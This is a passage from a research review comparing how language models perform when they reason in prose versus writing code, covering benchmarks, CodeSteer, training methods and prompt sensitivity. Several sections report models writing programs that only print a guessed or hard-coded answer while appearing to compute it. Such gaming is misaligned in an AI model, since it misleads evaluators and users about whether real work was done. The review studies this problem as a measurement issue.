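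Good programs can also look too simple. A long multiplication needs only one line, such as `print(48271 * 90533)`, which earns 0.25 points. Python can count the r's in "strawberry" with a single built-in function, which triggers none of the four rules. Even a complete search can go unlabeled as "searching" if it uses recursion (a function calling itself) or a loop inside an expression, because Python's syntax tree doesn't record either as a `for` or `while` statement.

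These faults matter less in CodeSteer, where a warning only leads the small model to consider another attempt, and the system scored lower without the checker. They would matter more to an evaluator reporting the share of answers that used symbolic code, who would need to compare the checker's results with human labels. Chen, Hao and colleagues don't provide that comparison.

For a puzzle like this one, a more direct test is to run the program again with different numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search finds a solution, such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), while the guess becomes 4 × 10 − (13 − 9), which is 36. This shows whether the program can solve the puzzle or only contains one answer to it, regardless of the program's length or complexity. The test is harder to use on a word problem, where the model has to translate the facts into code and different facts may need a different program.

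### Hard-coded answers in other tasks

Another research group, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), had described the problem in *Can LLMs Reason in the Wild with Programs?* a few months before the Game of 24 results came out. They required models to write programs for four kinds of question: school mathematics, formal logic, the order of steps in everyday activities, and multiple-choice questions about arguments, taken from law and business school admission tests (the ReClor dataset).

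On ReClor, the models often wrote what the researchers call trivial programs. Some contained the reasoning in comments and returned an answer, and others stored the answer as a constant. For a question about a study of dogs that stopped obeying commands when only their partners got treats, the model wrote a program that defines a class for dog behaviour, sets each of four properties to a made-up value and prints the values. The model added that the code "doesn't actually solve the problem and is intended for illustration only".

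A program about the eye is harder to recognize as a guess because it contains a real calculation and prints the right answer. It calculates an error rate for each of 100 temperatures but never uses the results. It then marks the second option as true and prints it.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues compared each program with a reference solution using CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between programs that runs from 0 to 1. They counted a program as trivial if it scored below 0.15. The results for three of the models on ReClor were:

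| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with a program | Correct, with a non-trivial program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 85% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 38% | 24% |

Although Yang and colleagues discuss Gemini's entire 46-point drop under the heading of trivial programs, 32 of those points come from correct answers with no program, and only 14 from programs that fell below the threshold. GPT-4 Turbo lost almost the same amount to trivial programs, though it nearly always wrote a program. These three models each lost less than one point in formal logic and in ordering everyday steps.

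The trivial programs were mostly in ReClor, whose questions have no obvious translation into code. A model that must write a program for them may have little choice but to pick an answer in prose and have the program print it. By contrast, a short program can completely solve the Game of 24, and GPT-4o had shown it could write one.

The 14-point figure is also rough. CodeBLEU measures resemblance to reference programs, so a sound but unusual program could fall below the threshold. Language models also wrote the reference programs. The researchers removed trivial ones by a vote of three models, but the vote agreed with human labels only 72% of the time on a test set. They acknowledge that some trivial programs probably remain among the ReClor references.

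Automatic judges did somewhat better on mathematics. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) reports that a judge based on the structure of the code agreed with human judgements 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a language model judge. But the paper uses a different standard for good code. It counts exhaustive search as a weakness, along with memorised answers, because the program gets the result without using mathematical rules. By that standard, the search program for the Game of 24 might do badly. I would not call either standard wrong, but an evaluator has to choose between asking whether the program computed the answer and whether the model understood the mathematics.

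### When the guesses are good

The gap between 5% and 88% depended on GPT-4o being bad at solving the puzzle in prose. When a better reasoner writes a program that only prints an answer, that answer will often be right.

o1-preview may already have been such a case. When Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues told it to use code, it wrote programs for 70% of the Game of 24 puzzles, and about 83% of those programs were right. Its prose answers in the same condition were right 80% of the time, and with the question alone it solved 78%, all in prose. The programs could have been searches, or they could have printed solutions that o1-preview had found in its hidden chain of thought. The scores fit both. With GPT-3.5, whose prose solved about 4% of the puzzles, a score of 91% leaves no such doubt.

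No one seems to have published a count of how often a model released in 2025 or 2026 writes code that searches for an answer and how often it writes code that prints a guess. The interpreter usage rates in the previous section don't distinguish between the two, though o4-mini's few attempts at the word-graph task suggest real computation. In some newer work on constraint problems, however, models asked to state a problem formally for a separate solver sometimes solve it in their own reasoning first and then hard-code the solution.

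If a current model did this on the Game of 24, its score on four-number puzzles might not drop. The difference would appear on puzzles too large for the model to solve in prose, which a search program could still solve until they became so large that it exceeded the time limit.

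## When writing code raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A model's success rate on a task depends on how often it writes code and how accurate it is in each answer mode. Let c be the code rate, a_code the accuracy of the answers that use code, and a_text the accuracy of the answers in prose. The success rate S is then

S = c × a_code + (1 − c) × a_text.

The equation is only bookkeeping, so it holds for any set of answers. GPT-4o's multiplications with a code interpreter, from the experiment by Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, make a simple example. The model used code for 77% of the questions and was always right, but only 7 in 23 of its prose answers were correct. So c is 0.77, a_code is 1.00, a_text is 7/23, or about 0.30, and

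S = 0.77 × 1.00 + 0.23 × 0.30 = 0.84.

A new prompt can change any of the three terms. GPT-4o counted letters in prose both times, but its success rate was 24% when it saw only the question and 71% when the prompt told it to use text, a difference due only to a_text. In the Game of 24, its rise from 5% to 88% came entirely from a_code. So a change in score after a prompt change isn't enough to tell whether the model switched modes.

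In the multiplication example, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70 points higher with code than with prose. This gap doesn't measure the effect of writing code, because GPT-4o chose which questions to code and the two accuracies come from different questions. On date questions, when GPT-3.5 had a code interpreter and chose the mode itself, it got 35% of its code answers right and 12% of its prose answers. That advantage for code disappeared when the prompt dictated the mode for every question, with 50% right in code and 53% in prose. GPT-3.5 may have left the harder questions to prose, or the interpreter setup may have hurt its prose more than its code, but these results don't show which.

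Comparing forced text with forced code is fairer because the model answers every question in both modes. However, a model told to use code can still write text-like code, which weakens the comparison.

### Code against prose, task by task

These are GPT-4o's success rates under the two forced conditions, from the largest gain with code to the largest loss:

| Task | Forced text | Forced code |
| --- | --- | --- |
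| Multiplication | 38% | 100% |
| Counting letters | 71% | 100% |
| Path planning | 44% | 71% |
| BoxNet | 30% | 37% |
| GSM-Hard | 80% | 82% |
| Following directions | 95% | 94% |
| Counting and probability | 87% | 84% |
| Geometry | 73% | 68% |
| Web of Lies | 86% | 79% |
| Ordering objects | 91% | 79% |
| Blocksworld | 52% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% |
| Dates | 88% | 64% |
| BoxLift | 57% | 30% |

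Each cell has about 300 trials, so chance could explain most of the gaps of up to seven points. Code clearly wins on three tasks and prose on about five. The Blocksworld row is weak evidence about code because GPT-4o mostly didn't follow the instruction on that task. Averaged over all 14 tasks, accuracy is 65% with prose and 67% with code. Someone who knew in advance which mode was better for each task would get 74%.

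Code does better in a larger comparison. *CodeSteer* tests GPT-4o on 37 tasks with 100 questions each, using either step-by-step prose or a prompt that asks for an analysis and then code. Code scored higher on 23 tasks and prose on 14. Code's biggest gains were on tasks that require exact work on characters and digits, such as inserting text into a string, where the success rate was 8% with prose and 100% with code. Prose did much better on a puzzle called constrained linear arrangement, scoring 84% to code's 60%.

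Better reasoning in prose removes only some of code's advantage. In the same comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, working without code, solved every Blocksworld problem but only 43% of the multiplications and none of the Sudokus.

Whether code helps on a given task also depends on the model that writes it. BoxLift scores from Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues run in both directions:

| Model | Forced text | Forced code | Analysis first, then code |
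| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 56 | 86 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 30 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 41 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 12 | 8 |

o1-preview and GPT-4o were equally good at this task in prose. The first gained 30 points from an order to write code and the second lost 27, though GPT-4o did better with code than with prose once it could analyse the problem first. Nobody can say whether BoxLift is a task for code without naming the model and the prompt.

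### How the programs failed

In one of the date questions, Jane quit her job on March 20, 2020, and 176 days have passed since then. The task is to find the date one year ago from today. GPT-4o got it right in prose. It counted forward month by month to September 12, 2020, then went back a year to September 12, 2019, which was one of the five options.

Its program read the current date from the computer, subtracted 365 days, and looked for the result among the options. The 176 days do not appear in the program. All the options are in 1970 or 2019, so a run in 2024 would have found no match and stopped with an error.

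A correct program is hardly longer, because `date(2020, 3, 20) + timedelta(days=176)` gives the date the question calls "today". GPT-4o misread "today" as the actual current date, which Python's `today()` function returns, but had no trouble with the arithmetic. The AutoGen instructions may encourage this mistake, because they list getting the current date as a reason to write code. With those instructions joined to the question, GPT-4o scored 65% on the date questions, about the same as when it was forced to write code.

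Code failed differently on the BoxLift example, in which five lifters of different strengths must lift 20 boxes within eight steps. Lifters can combine to lift a heavy box, but each can act only once per step. GPT-4o's program went into an endless loop and hit the harness's time limit, so it returned nothing. The model's prose answer to the same question was an intuitive plan that was partly right. A mistake in one step of a prose plan doesn't necessarily ruin the rest.

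Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute such failures to the number of parts these programs need. A planner for BoxLift, BoxNet or Blocksworld has to check the constraints, look for a short plan and simulate the moves, and an error in any part makes the answer wrong. In BoxNet, each robot arm can reach only its own cell, so boxes must pass from cell to cell to a goal of the right colour. GPT-4o scored 1% on BoxNet when it analysed the problem and then wrote code. In Blocksworld, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7b both scored 0% with code, compared with 13% and 8% in prose.

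### The dispute over output formats

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues offer another explanation for the date questions, which is that a strict format such as code leaves a model less room to reason. They cite *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested formats such as JSON, a notation that stores data in named fields. On the school problems of GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76% in ordinary text and 49% when it had to fill in prescribed JSON fields, averaged over nine versions of the prompt.

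Several details in that paper suggest that something other than the format itself lowered the scores. When the prompt asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, GPT-3.5 scored 75%. On a task about joining the last letters of words, its JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% in text to 23% with prescribed fields, but the paper lists a 60% parsing error rate for that model with JSON on GSM8K, enough to account for most of the drop. On classification tasks, structured formats did not generally lower accuracy and sometimes raised it.

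Kurt wrote the rebuttal *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company that makes tools for structured output and so has an interest in the result. He found that the text and JSON prompts differed in more than format. One JSON prompt told Llama-3-8B that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With better-matched prompts, the model scored higher with enforced structure than without it: 78% versus 77% on GSM8K, 77% versus 73% on last letters, and 44% versus 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

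Kurt concludes that structure improves performance, but these results are too weak to show this. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. His evidence that the original comparison was unfair is much stronger. He also re-graded one set of recorded last-letter answers three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern for extracting the answer, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser, and 61% with a more forgiving pattern.

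The effect still appeared in an independent test of Google's Gemini. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* reports 97% accuracy on a shuffled-objects task when the model answered in natural language, and 86% when its answer had to follow a JSON schema, which specifies the fields. Two papers from 2026 examine in more detail when a format lowers accuracy.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with four formats. All six open models lost accuracy on average. The study separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with software that blocks any token that would break the format. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect appeared with the request alone. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.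 Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a quite different result for one of those models. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% when it had to answer in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 89%. The JSON format in *The Format Tax* has one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, whereas Fan's 1,774-character instructions require the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, every step with a check, and the answer. Much of Haiku's loss came from reaching the token limit set in the harness before it finished.

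The token limit doesn't explain the whole drop. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even when it was allowed four times as many tokens and no answer was cut short. Equally detailed instructions for a prose answer lowered its score by only about nine points. Fan interprets this as a sign that filling in the format competes with reasoning when a model is near the edge of its ability. Even Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower with JSON on competition mathematics, 91% against 96%, but the difference is seven questions out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

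A format can lower accuracy, mostly when it cuts the reasoning short, puts the answer first or adds demands to a task the model already does poorly. It is unclear how much of this applies to programs. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code, because a program's syntax is part of what makes it correct. The date questions allow a rough check. If writing code lowered accuracy only by leaving too little room to reason, asking for an analysis before the code should have restored most of the loss. It restored 8 of 24 points for GPT-4o, 13 of 28 for GPT-4o-mini and 9 of 17 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lack of room to reason may therefore explain about a third to a half of the loss in these models. The program that read the computer's clock is an example of the remaining loss, because its prompt asked for an analysis first.

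### Is it the code, or running it?

Switching a model from reasoning in prose to writing code for an interpreter changes both its notation and what carries out the steps. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated these changes by adding an intermediate condition in which the model writes a program and then works out the program's output in its own text. The study ran six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, three times on each of 1,113 problems. The problems came from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and route planning.

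| How the model reached its answer | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning in prose | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and simulating it | 17.4% |
| The same program, run by Python | 48.8% |

The difference between the first two is 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the program added 31.5 points, with an interval from 29.2 to 33.7. Gao and colleagues' early test of Codex without an interpreter had suggested a similar result, but it did not include a direct comparison on identical programs.

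Tong and colleagues also explain when running a program could be worse than having the model simulate it. Running it in Python helps when the program is right but the model simulates it wrongly, which happened in 33.1% of cases. It hurts when the program is wrong but the model still reaches the right answer, which happened in 1.6%. The difference between these rates is Python's 31.5-point advantage. The models misjudged the output of about two thirds of their correct programs, and reached the right answer for only about 3% of the faulty ones.

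The result makes it less likely that code notation by itself restricts reasoning, at least on algorithmic problems. Date questions and robot planning, where GPT-4o lost accuracy, need more translation from words into code. The prose condition also restricted the format of answers, because the harness required JSON in every condition, and Fan's results suggest that this could have lowered accuracy for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The Python environment included PuLP, a library for optimisation problems, which probably helped on the hardest optimisation tasks, where running the code raised the success rate from 17% to 70%.

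The paper proves only for a simple linear model that code is never a worse notation than prose. The proof assumes that prose carries the same useful information as code, plus extra noise. This nearly assumes the conclusion, so the experiment is better evidence.

For stronger models there is only a small test on 350 problems, and the software dropped answers that it couldn't parse:

| Model | Prose | Simulated program | Program run by Python |
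| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 149 of 350 (43%) | 145 of 350 (41%) | 175 of 324 (54%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 174 of 330 (53%) | 116 of 158 (73%) | 107 of 138 (78%) |

If the dropped answers count as wrong, GPT-5.4 still does best with Python, at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 then scores 50% in prose and 31% with Python, so its apparent gain of 25 points becomes a loss of 19. Neither way of counting is obviously right, since the dropped answers may have contained good programs in a form the software wasn't set up to handle. Running code seems to help GPT-5.4 less than it helps the older models, and the test doesn't show whether it helps or hurts Opus 4.6.

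### When the harness looks like the model

A fault in the testing software could be mistaken for a lack of ability, both in Claude Opus 4.6's missing answers and in the same paper's main results. On ten of the 40 tasks, including tasks in sorting and scheduling, all six models scored 0% in every condition, even when Python ran their programs. Models of this kind can write a program that sorts a list, so the zeros probably don't show a limit on what the models can do. The paper doesn't explain the zeros, but one possible cause is a grader that expected answers in an unusual form. These tasks supply only 106 of the 1,113 problems, so they hardly affect the overall result.

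The clearest case is the multiplication task in Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% both when told to use code and with a code interpreter, but 1% with the AutoGen instructions joined to the question. It still wrote programs for 98% of its answers, but the harness marked them all wrong. In the equation, c was 0.98 and a_code was zero.

If a model can write a correct multiplication program every time, a longer prompt is very unlikely to make it fail every time. The paper gives no cause, so the explanation here is inferred. The harness could evidently extract and run GPT-4o-mini's programs under these instructions, because the model scored 100% on counting letters with the same prompt, using code every time. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet also scored 100% on multiplication with that prompt. The problem is therefore probably specific to GPT-4o-mini's multiplication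 programs. They may have computed the product without printing it, or printed it with commas between the digits or inside a sentence that the grader couldn't match.

The error, if it is one, also affects how this prompt ranks against the others. GPT-4o-mini's average normalised score with it was 71.8, fifth of the seven original conditions. With 100% on multiplication, the average would have been about 78.9, second only to the code interpreter. Reading a few of the failed programs alongside their output would show whether the model or the harness was at fault.

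## Training and guiding models to choose between code and prose

GPT-4o would have done better on the 14 tasks in the previous section if it had used whichever of code or prose worked better for each one. Researchers have tried to achieve that gain by having a second model direct the first, by training the model itself, and by simpler methods such as combining two answers. Several of these methods raise average scores, but researchers have hardly tested whether they also make a model less dependent on the wording of its prompt.

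### A small model that directs a larger one

In CodeSteer, GPT-4o answers the questions and a much smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, guides it. The system works in rounds:

1. The guide reads the question and tells GPT-4o to use code or prose.
2. GPT-4o gives a complete answer. If the answer is a program, the software runs it.
3. Two checkers examine the answer. The Symbolic Checker, described earlier, estimates whether a program does any real computing. The Self-answer Checker has GPT-4o write and run a program that tests the answer.
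4. The guide reads the results and either accepts the answer or writes a new instruction. It might ask for a more thorough search, or for prose after several programs have failed.
5. The process ends when the guide accepts an answer, or after five rounds.

To train the guide, Chen, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o play both parts with extra hints, and kept 12,000 exchanges that ended in a correct answer. They then fine-tuned the small model (trained it further) on these exchanges. An exchange can end correctly whether it starts with code or prose, so the examples don't show which start is better. The researchers gave the last two rounds double weight, and then trained the guide on 5,500 pairs of instructions in which one had led to better results.

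The researchers used a scoring rule to decide which instruction in each pair was better. A correct final answer in round *i* scores 15 − *i*, and a wrong one scores −*i*. An earlier instruction gets the average score of the continuations sampled from it. Because a wrong answer scores higher in round 2 (−2) than in round 5 (−5), the rule could teach the guide to give up early. To prevent this, the researchers used only pairs in which at least one instruction had a positive score.

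On 37 tasks, CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's normalised score from 53.3 to 86.4. The average success rate, without normalisation, rose from about 47% to about 75%. CodeSteer's guide model had trained on other questions from 28 of the tasks, but the normalised score rose even more on the nine tasks left out of its training, from 34.5 to 81.3.

Simpler systems achieved part of the gain:

| System, with GPT-4o answering | Score |
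| --- | --- |
| Question alone | 53.3 |
| Analysis first, then code | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o as its own guide, with hints and both checkers | 74.8 |
| CodeSteer without the Self-answer Checker | 75.0 |
| CodeSteer without the Symbolic Checker | 77.3 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model that picks code or prose once | 77.9 |
| CodeSteer | 86.4 |

Telling GPT-4o to analyse every problem and then write code produced half of CodeSteer's improvement without a guide. Using whichever of prose and code did better on each task would have raised GPT-4o's average success rate further, to 67%, still below CodeSteer's 75%. In the Game of 24, GPT-4o solved 23% of the puzzles in prose, 11% with code and 93% with CodeSteer. Much of the guide's value must therefore come from getting GPT-4o to write better programs and try again.

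CodeSteer also scored higher than OpenAI's o1, which got 82.7, but the comparison is uneven. CodeSteer could run code, had a second model to guide it and could make up to five attempts, while o1 only reasoned in prose. Tong and colleagues found that running programs can help a great deal by itself.

CodeSteer and o1 are also closer than their averages suggest. CodeSteer did better on 15 tasks, o1 did better on 20, and they tied on two. CodeSteer's lead in plain success rate comes almost entirely from Sudoku, where it solved every puzzle and o1 solved none. Without Sudoku, the averages are 74.5% and 74.3%. A fairer test would give o1 an interpreter or let CodeSteer guide o1.

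Chen, Hao and colleagues tried the guide with three other models, on five tasks where it had clearly affected GPT-4o. Scores rose by an average of 41.8 points, although choosing the tasks this way probably inflates the figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, going from 4% to 87% on the eight queens puzzle. On the same puzzle, Mistral Large fell from 60% to 41%.

### Training the model itself

A guide adds a second model and several rounds to every answer. The alternative is to train the answering model to decide when to write code. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, using 107 for training and 37 for testing. The trained model reasons in prose, can stop up to eight times to run a Python program, and then answers.

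Training began with 6,500 worked examples by GPT-4o, all with correct final answers. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model wrote five answers to each question and a reward rule scored them. A correct answer earned 1 point whether the model used code or prose, with small adjustments for format and for taking too many turns. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

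With this method, the model learns little from questions it always or never gets right, because all five answers then score about the same. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The researchers therefore ranked the questions by 4*p*(1 − *p*), estimating *p* from 20 attempts using four prompting strategies. A question solved half the time gets 1, and one solved 90% of the time gets 0.36. Training started with the highest-ranked quarter and added the other quarters in stages.

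These are the 14-billion-parameter model's success rates:

| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Training tasks | Test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, prose only | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Untrained, with an interpreter | 35.9% | 44.4% |
| After the worked examples | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on all questions at once | 63.9% | 63.6% |
| After reinforcement learning in stages | 68.8% | 72.4% |

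Offering the untrained model an interpreter didn't help overall. On the test tasks, average accuracy changed little because gains and losses nearly canceled out. Accuracy rose from 22% to 34% on seven tasks from the CodeSteer collection, but fell from 80% to 70% on seven from Big-Bench-Hard, a set of mostly language and logic problems. On the training tasks, the losses outweighed the gains.

The final model slightly outperformed GPT-4o with OpenAI's interpreter, which scored 70.9% on the test tasks. But Qwen3-14B, a later model of similar size, scored 62.4% in prose without this training. The 28-point gain over an older model's prose score is therefore weak evidence of how much the same method would improve a current model.

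Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write worked training examples, using some prompts that let it choose its approach and others that made it switch between prose and code. They also tried a single generic prompt, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on those examples was less accurate.

The experiment doesn't test whether training on varied prompts makes a model less sensitive to wording. The prompts varied in problem-solving strategy as well as wording. The reported result is accuracy, and the prompt designed for the trained model has a single fixed wording. Testing both versions of the model with several paraphrases of that prompt would have shown whether varied training data made it more stable.

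A training method that works for one model may also fail for another. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) added behaviours such as checking intermediate results and revising failed attempts to an existing training method. Two of their three models improved, with Qwen2.5-7B gaining 10.7% in the reinforcement learning stage, but the third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with the existing method.

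### Combining answers and rating confidence

Two simpler methods from Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues need no training. In the first, the model answers once in prose and once in code, and then combines the two into a final answer. The second is the confidence rating described earlier. Their normalised scores were:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Mixtral-8x7b | Average of six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
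| Forced text | 79.9 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 73.9 |
| Forced code | 80.3 | 93.3 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Combined answers | 88.1 | 90.2 | 73.6 | 79.5 |
| Self-rated confidence | 86.9 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

Self-rating worked well for GPT-4o but did worse on average than always using prose. With self-rating, o1-preview solved only 38% of the BoxLift problems, compared with 86% when told to use code. A model's stated confidence is evidently a poor basis for choosing between code and prose unless someone has checked it for that model.

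Combining answers did best on average in this experiment, but not on CodeSteer's 37 tasks, where GPT-4o scored 63.1 by combining answers and 69.6 with code alone. In Sudoku, its programs solved every puzzle, but the combined answers were right only 12% of the time. Either GPT-4o rejected most of the correct grids or it garbled them while writing the final answer. Fine-tuning a small model to combine the answers didn't help; it scored 62.4.

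Having many candidate answers makes it more likely that one is correct, but the correct one still has to be picked. In *TUMIX*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 15 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 on each question, with different prompts and different access to code and web search. Each version saw all the others' answers before trying again. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, at least one candidate was correct for 65% or more of the questions, but the final answer was correct for only about 34%.

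Some of that gap comes from luck, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question may include the right option by chance. However, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate fell from round to round, so the models were discarding correct answers. TUMIX still scored 3.55 points higher on average than the strongest competing method with a similar amount of compute.

### Routers

A router chooses a method before the model answers, which avoids generating several answers. One router in the CodeSteer comparison was a trained model that chose once between code and prose. It scored 77.9, well above both methods of combining answers.

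In *HybridMind*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested routers that chose whether GPT-4o should answer a logic question in prose or translate it into formal logic for a separate program to solve. On 226 questions, the two modes had almost the same accuracy, 70.4% and 70.8%, but each solved some questions that the other missed. A perfect router would have reached 88.1%. The best router tested, GPT-3.5 given two worked examples, reached 76.5%.

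That is a modest improvement over taking a majority vote of eight prose answers, which scored 73.9%. The difference is six questions, and the researchers compared about ten routers on the same test set, so the best router's score may be partly due to luck. On the MATH benchmark, where the symbolic mode was Python, their best router scored only 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o answering in prose. Several other models they tried as routers picked prose for every question.

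Other routers choose a prompt style. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, trained one to choose among 12 short additions to a programming question, such as "think step by step" or "keep it simple". It chose based on the internal activity of the small model that would write the code. In seven of eight settings, the router's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best single style.

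The router scored lower than the best style in all eight settings, and half of the tests used only about 82 problems, too few to detect small differences, so the two may not be equally good. The best style may also have had an advantage because it was chosen after the results were known. Still, a developer who can try all 12 styles on sample problems might do just as well without a router.

### Using code only when it helps

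Two studies from 2026 trained image-reading models to use code selectively. In *AIR*, Han, Lan and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for running code successfully, but only while the share of its answers using code stayed within set limits. Without such limits, the model could end up using code in nearly every answer, and training then collapsed after about 750 steps.

Using code more often also brought little benefit. When the share of answers using code rose from about 10% to 70%, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.2 points. The full method improved the original model by 6.1 points, but reinforcement learning without tools improved it by 4.8. Han, Lan and colleagues note that these benchmarks contain few problems that require heavy computation, so the result probably understates how much code can help elsewhere.

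*Beacon* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the training reward depend on whether code was necessary. The model answers each question several times. If any prose answer is correct, correct prose answers get a reward of 1 and correct answers with code get 0.25. If every prose answer is wrong, correct answers with code get 1. The model therefore has an incentive to avoid code on easy questions but can use it freely on hard ones.

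To test this, the researchers first had the model answer each question five times with tools forbidden. They called a question easy if at least four answers were right and hard if at most one was. When code was allowed, the model used it in 95% of its answers to hard questions and 77% of its answers to easy ones. It therefore adapts only a little to difficulty and still writes code for most questions it can reliably answer without it. Allowing code raised its overall accuracy from 51.6% to 53.5%.

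*Beacon* also includes a rare comparison of individual answers under two prompts, one forbidding tools and one allowing them. Wang and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly under the first prompt and answered in prose again under the second. With tools allowed, it was still right 91% of the time, compared with 71% to 83% for three similar models. This is some evidence that its prose reasoning is more stable, although ordinary randomness between runs also affects the figures. The measure leaves out every case in which the model switched to code. It also doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because the two prompts gave different instructions.

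### Higher averages and untested wording

None of these studies reports how much a model's scores vary across paraphrases of the same request before and after it learns to choose between code and prose. A higher average score doesn't show that this variation has shrunk. If two wordings give scores of 40% and 60% before training and 70% and 90% afterwards, the average has risen by 30 points, but the scores still differ by 20 points.

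Training could even make the score more sensitive to wording. By the equation in the previous section, if accuracy within each mode stays the same, a change of Δc in the code rate changes the success rate by

Δc × (a_code − a_text).

Suppose a model is 60% accurate in code and 50% in prose. If a paraphrase lowers its code rate by 20 percentage points, its score falls by two points. If training raises its accuracy in code to 90% and leaves prose at 50%, the same change lowers its score by eight points. Training makes scores more stable only if it makes the code rate steadier or brings the two accuracies closer together.

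Research on other kinds of training gives some reason to doubt that training will make models much less sensitive to prompts. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning models to follow instructions raises average performance but does little to reduce prompt sensitivity. Larger models aren't necessarily less sensitive either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites tests of Llama 2 chat models in which the 70-billion-parameter version performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its performance varied slightly more across prompts.

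Tests of reasoning models are more encouraging, though they don't involve the choice between code and prose. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports only modest changes in accuracy when a small Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning received five paraphrases of its system prompt. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), rephrasing the questions lowered performance by an average of 6.8% for fully trained models and 4.0% for a model that had completed only the initial stage of training. The paper describes the trained models as robust to paraphrasing, and the drop is small, but further training didn't reduce it.

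*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) makes the right kind of comparison by giving the same model a fixed set of paraphrased instructions before and after fine-tuning. Applying this design to *R1-Code-Interpreter* would mean testing the model with the same paraphrases before and after training, and recording its answer and mode for each question.

The wording of test questions can affect whether training appears to have worked. *MemToC* (2026) tests how models respond when a tool's output contradicts their stored knowledge, using three wordings of each question. One version of Mistral, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, failed the benchmark's criterion when results for all three wordings were pooled, but passed under one of the paraphrases.

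## How prompt and tool settings change benchmark rankings

People often use benchmarks to rank models, and the order can change while the models and the tasks stay the same. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues gave three GPT models a code interpreter for the Game of 24. One prompt contained only the question, and the other added the sentence "Use code to answer the following question". These were the success rates:

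| Model | Question alone | With the added sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 63% |

The added sentence moved GPT-3.5 from first place to last, and the gaps are far too wide to be due to chance. GPT-4o improved because it switched from answering every puzzle in prose to writing code for 94% of them. The other two models wrote code for every puzzle under both prompts, so only the quality of their programs changed. GPT-3.5's programs probably went from searching for solutions to printing guesses, as they did when it was told to use code without an interpreter.

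Which ranking is relevant depends on how someone uses the model. The first column applies to someone who types in the puzzle and leaves the method to the model, and the second to someone who asks for code. Neither column shows which model is best at writing a search program. GPT-4o's results are very poor in the first column and mediocre in the second, but it solved 88% of the puzzles with the AutoGen instructions added to the question and no interpreter.

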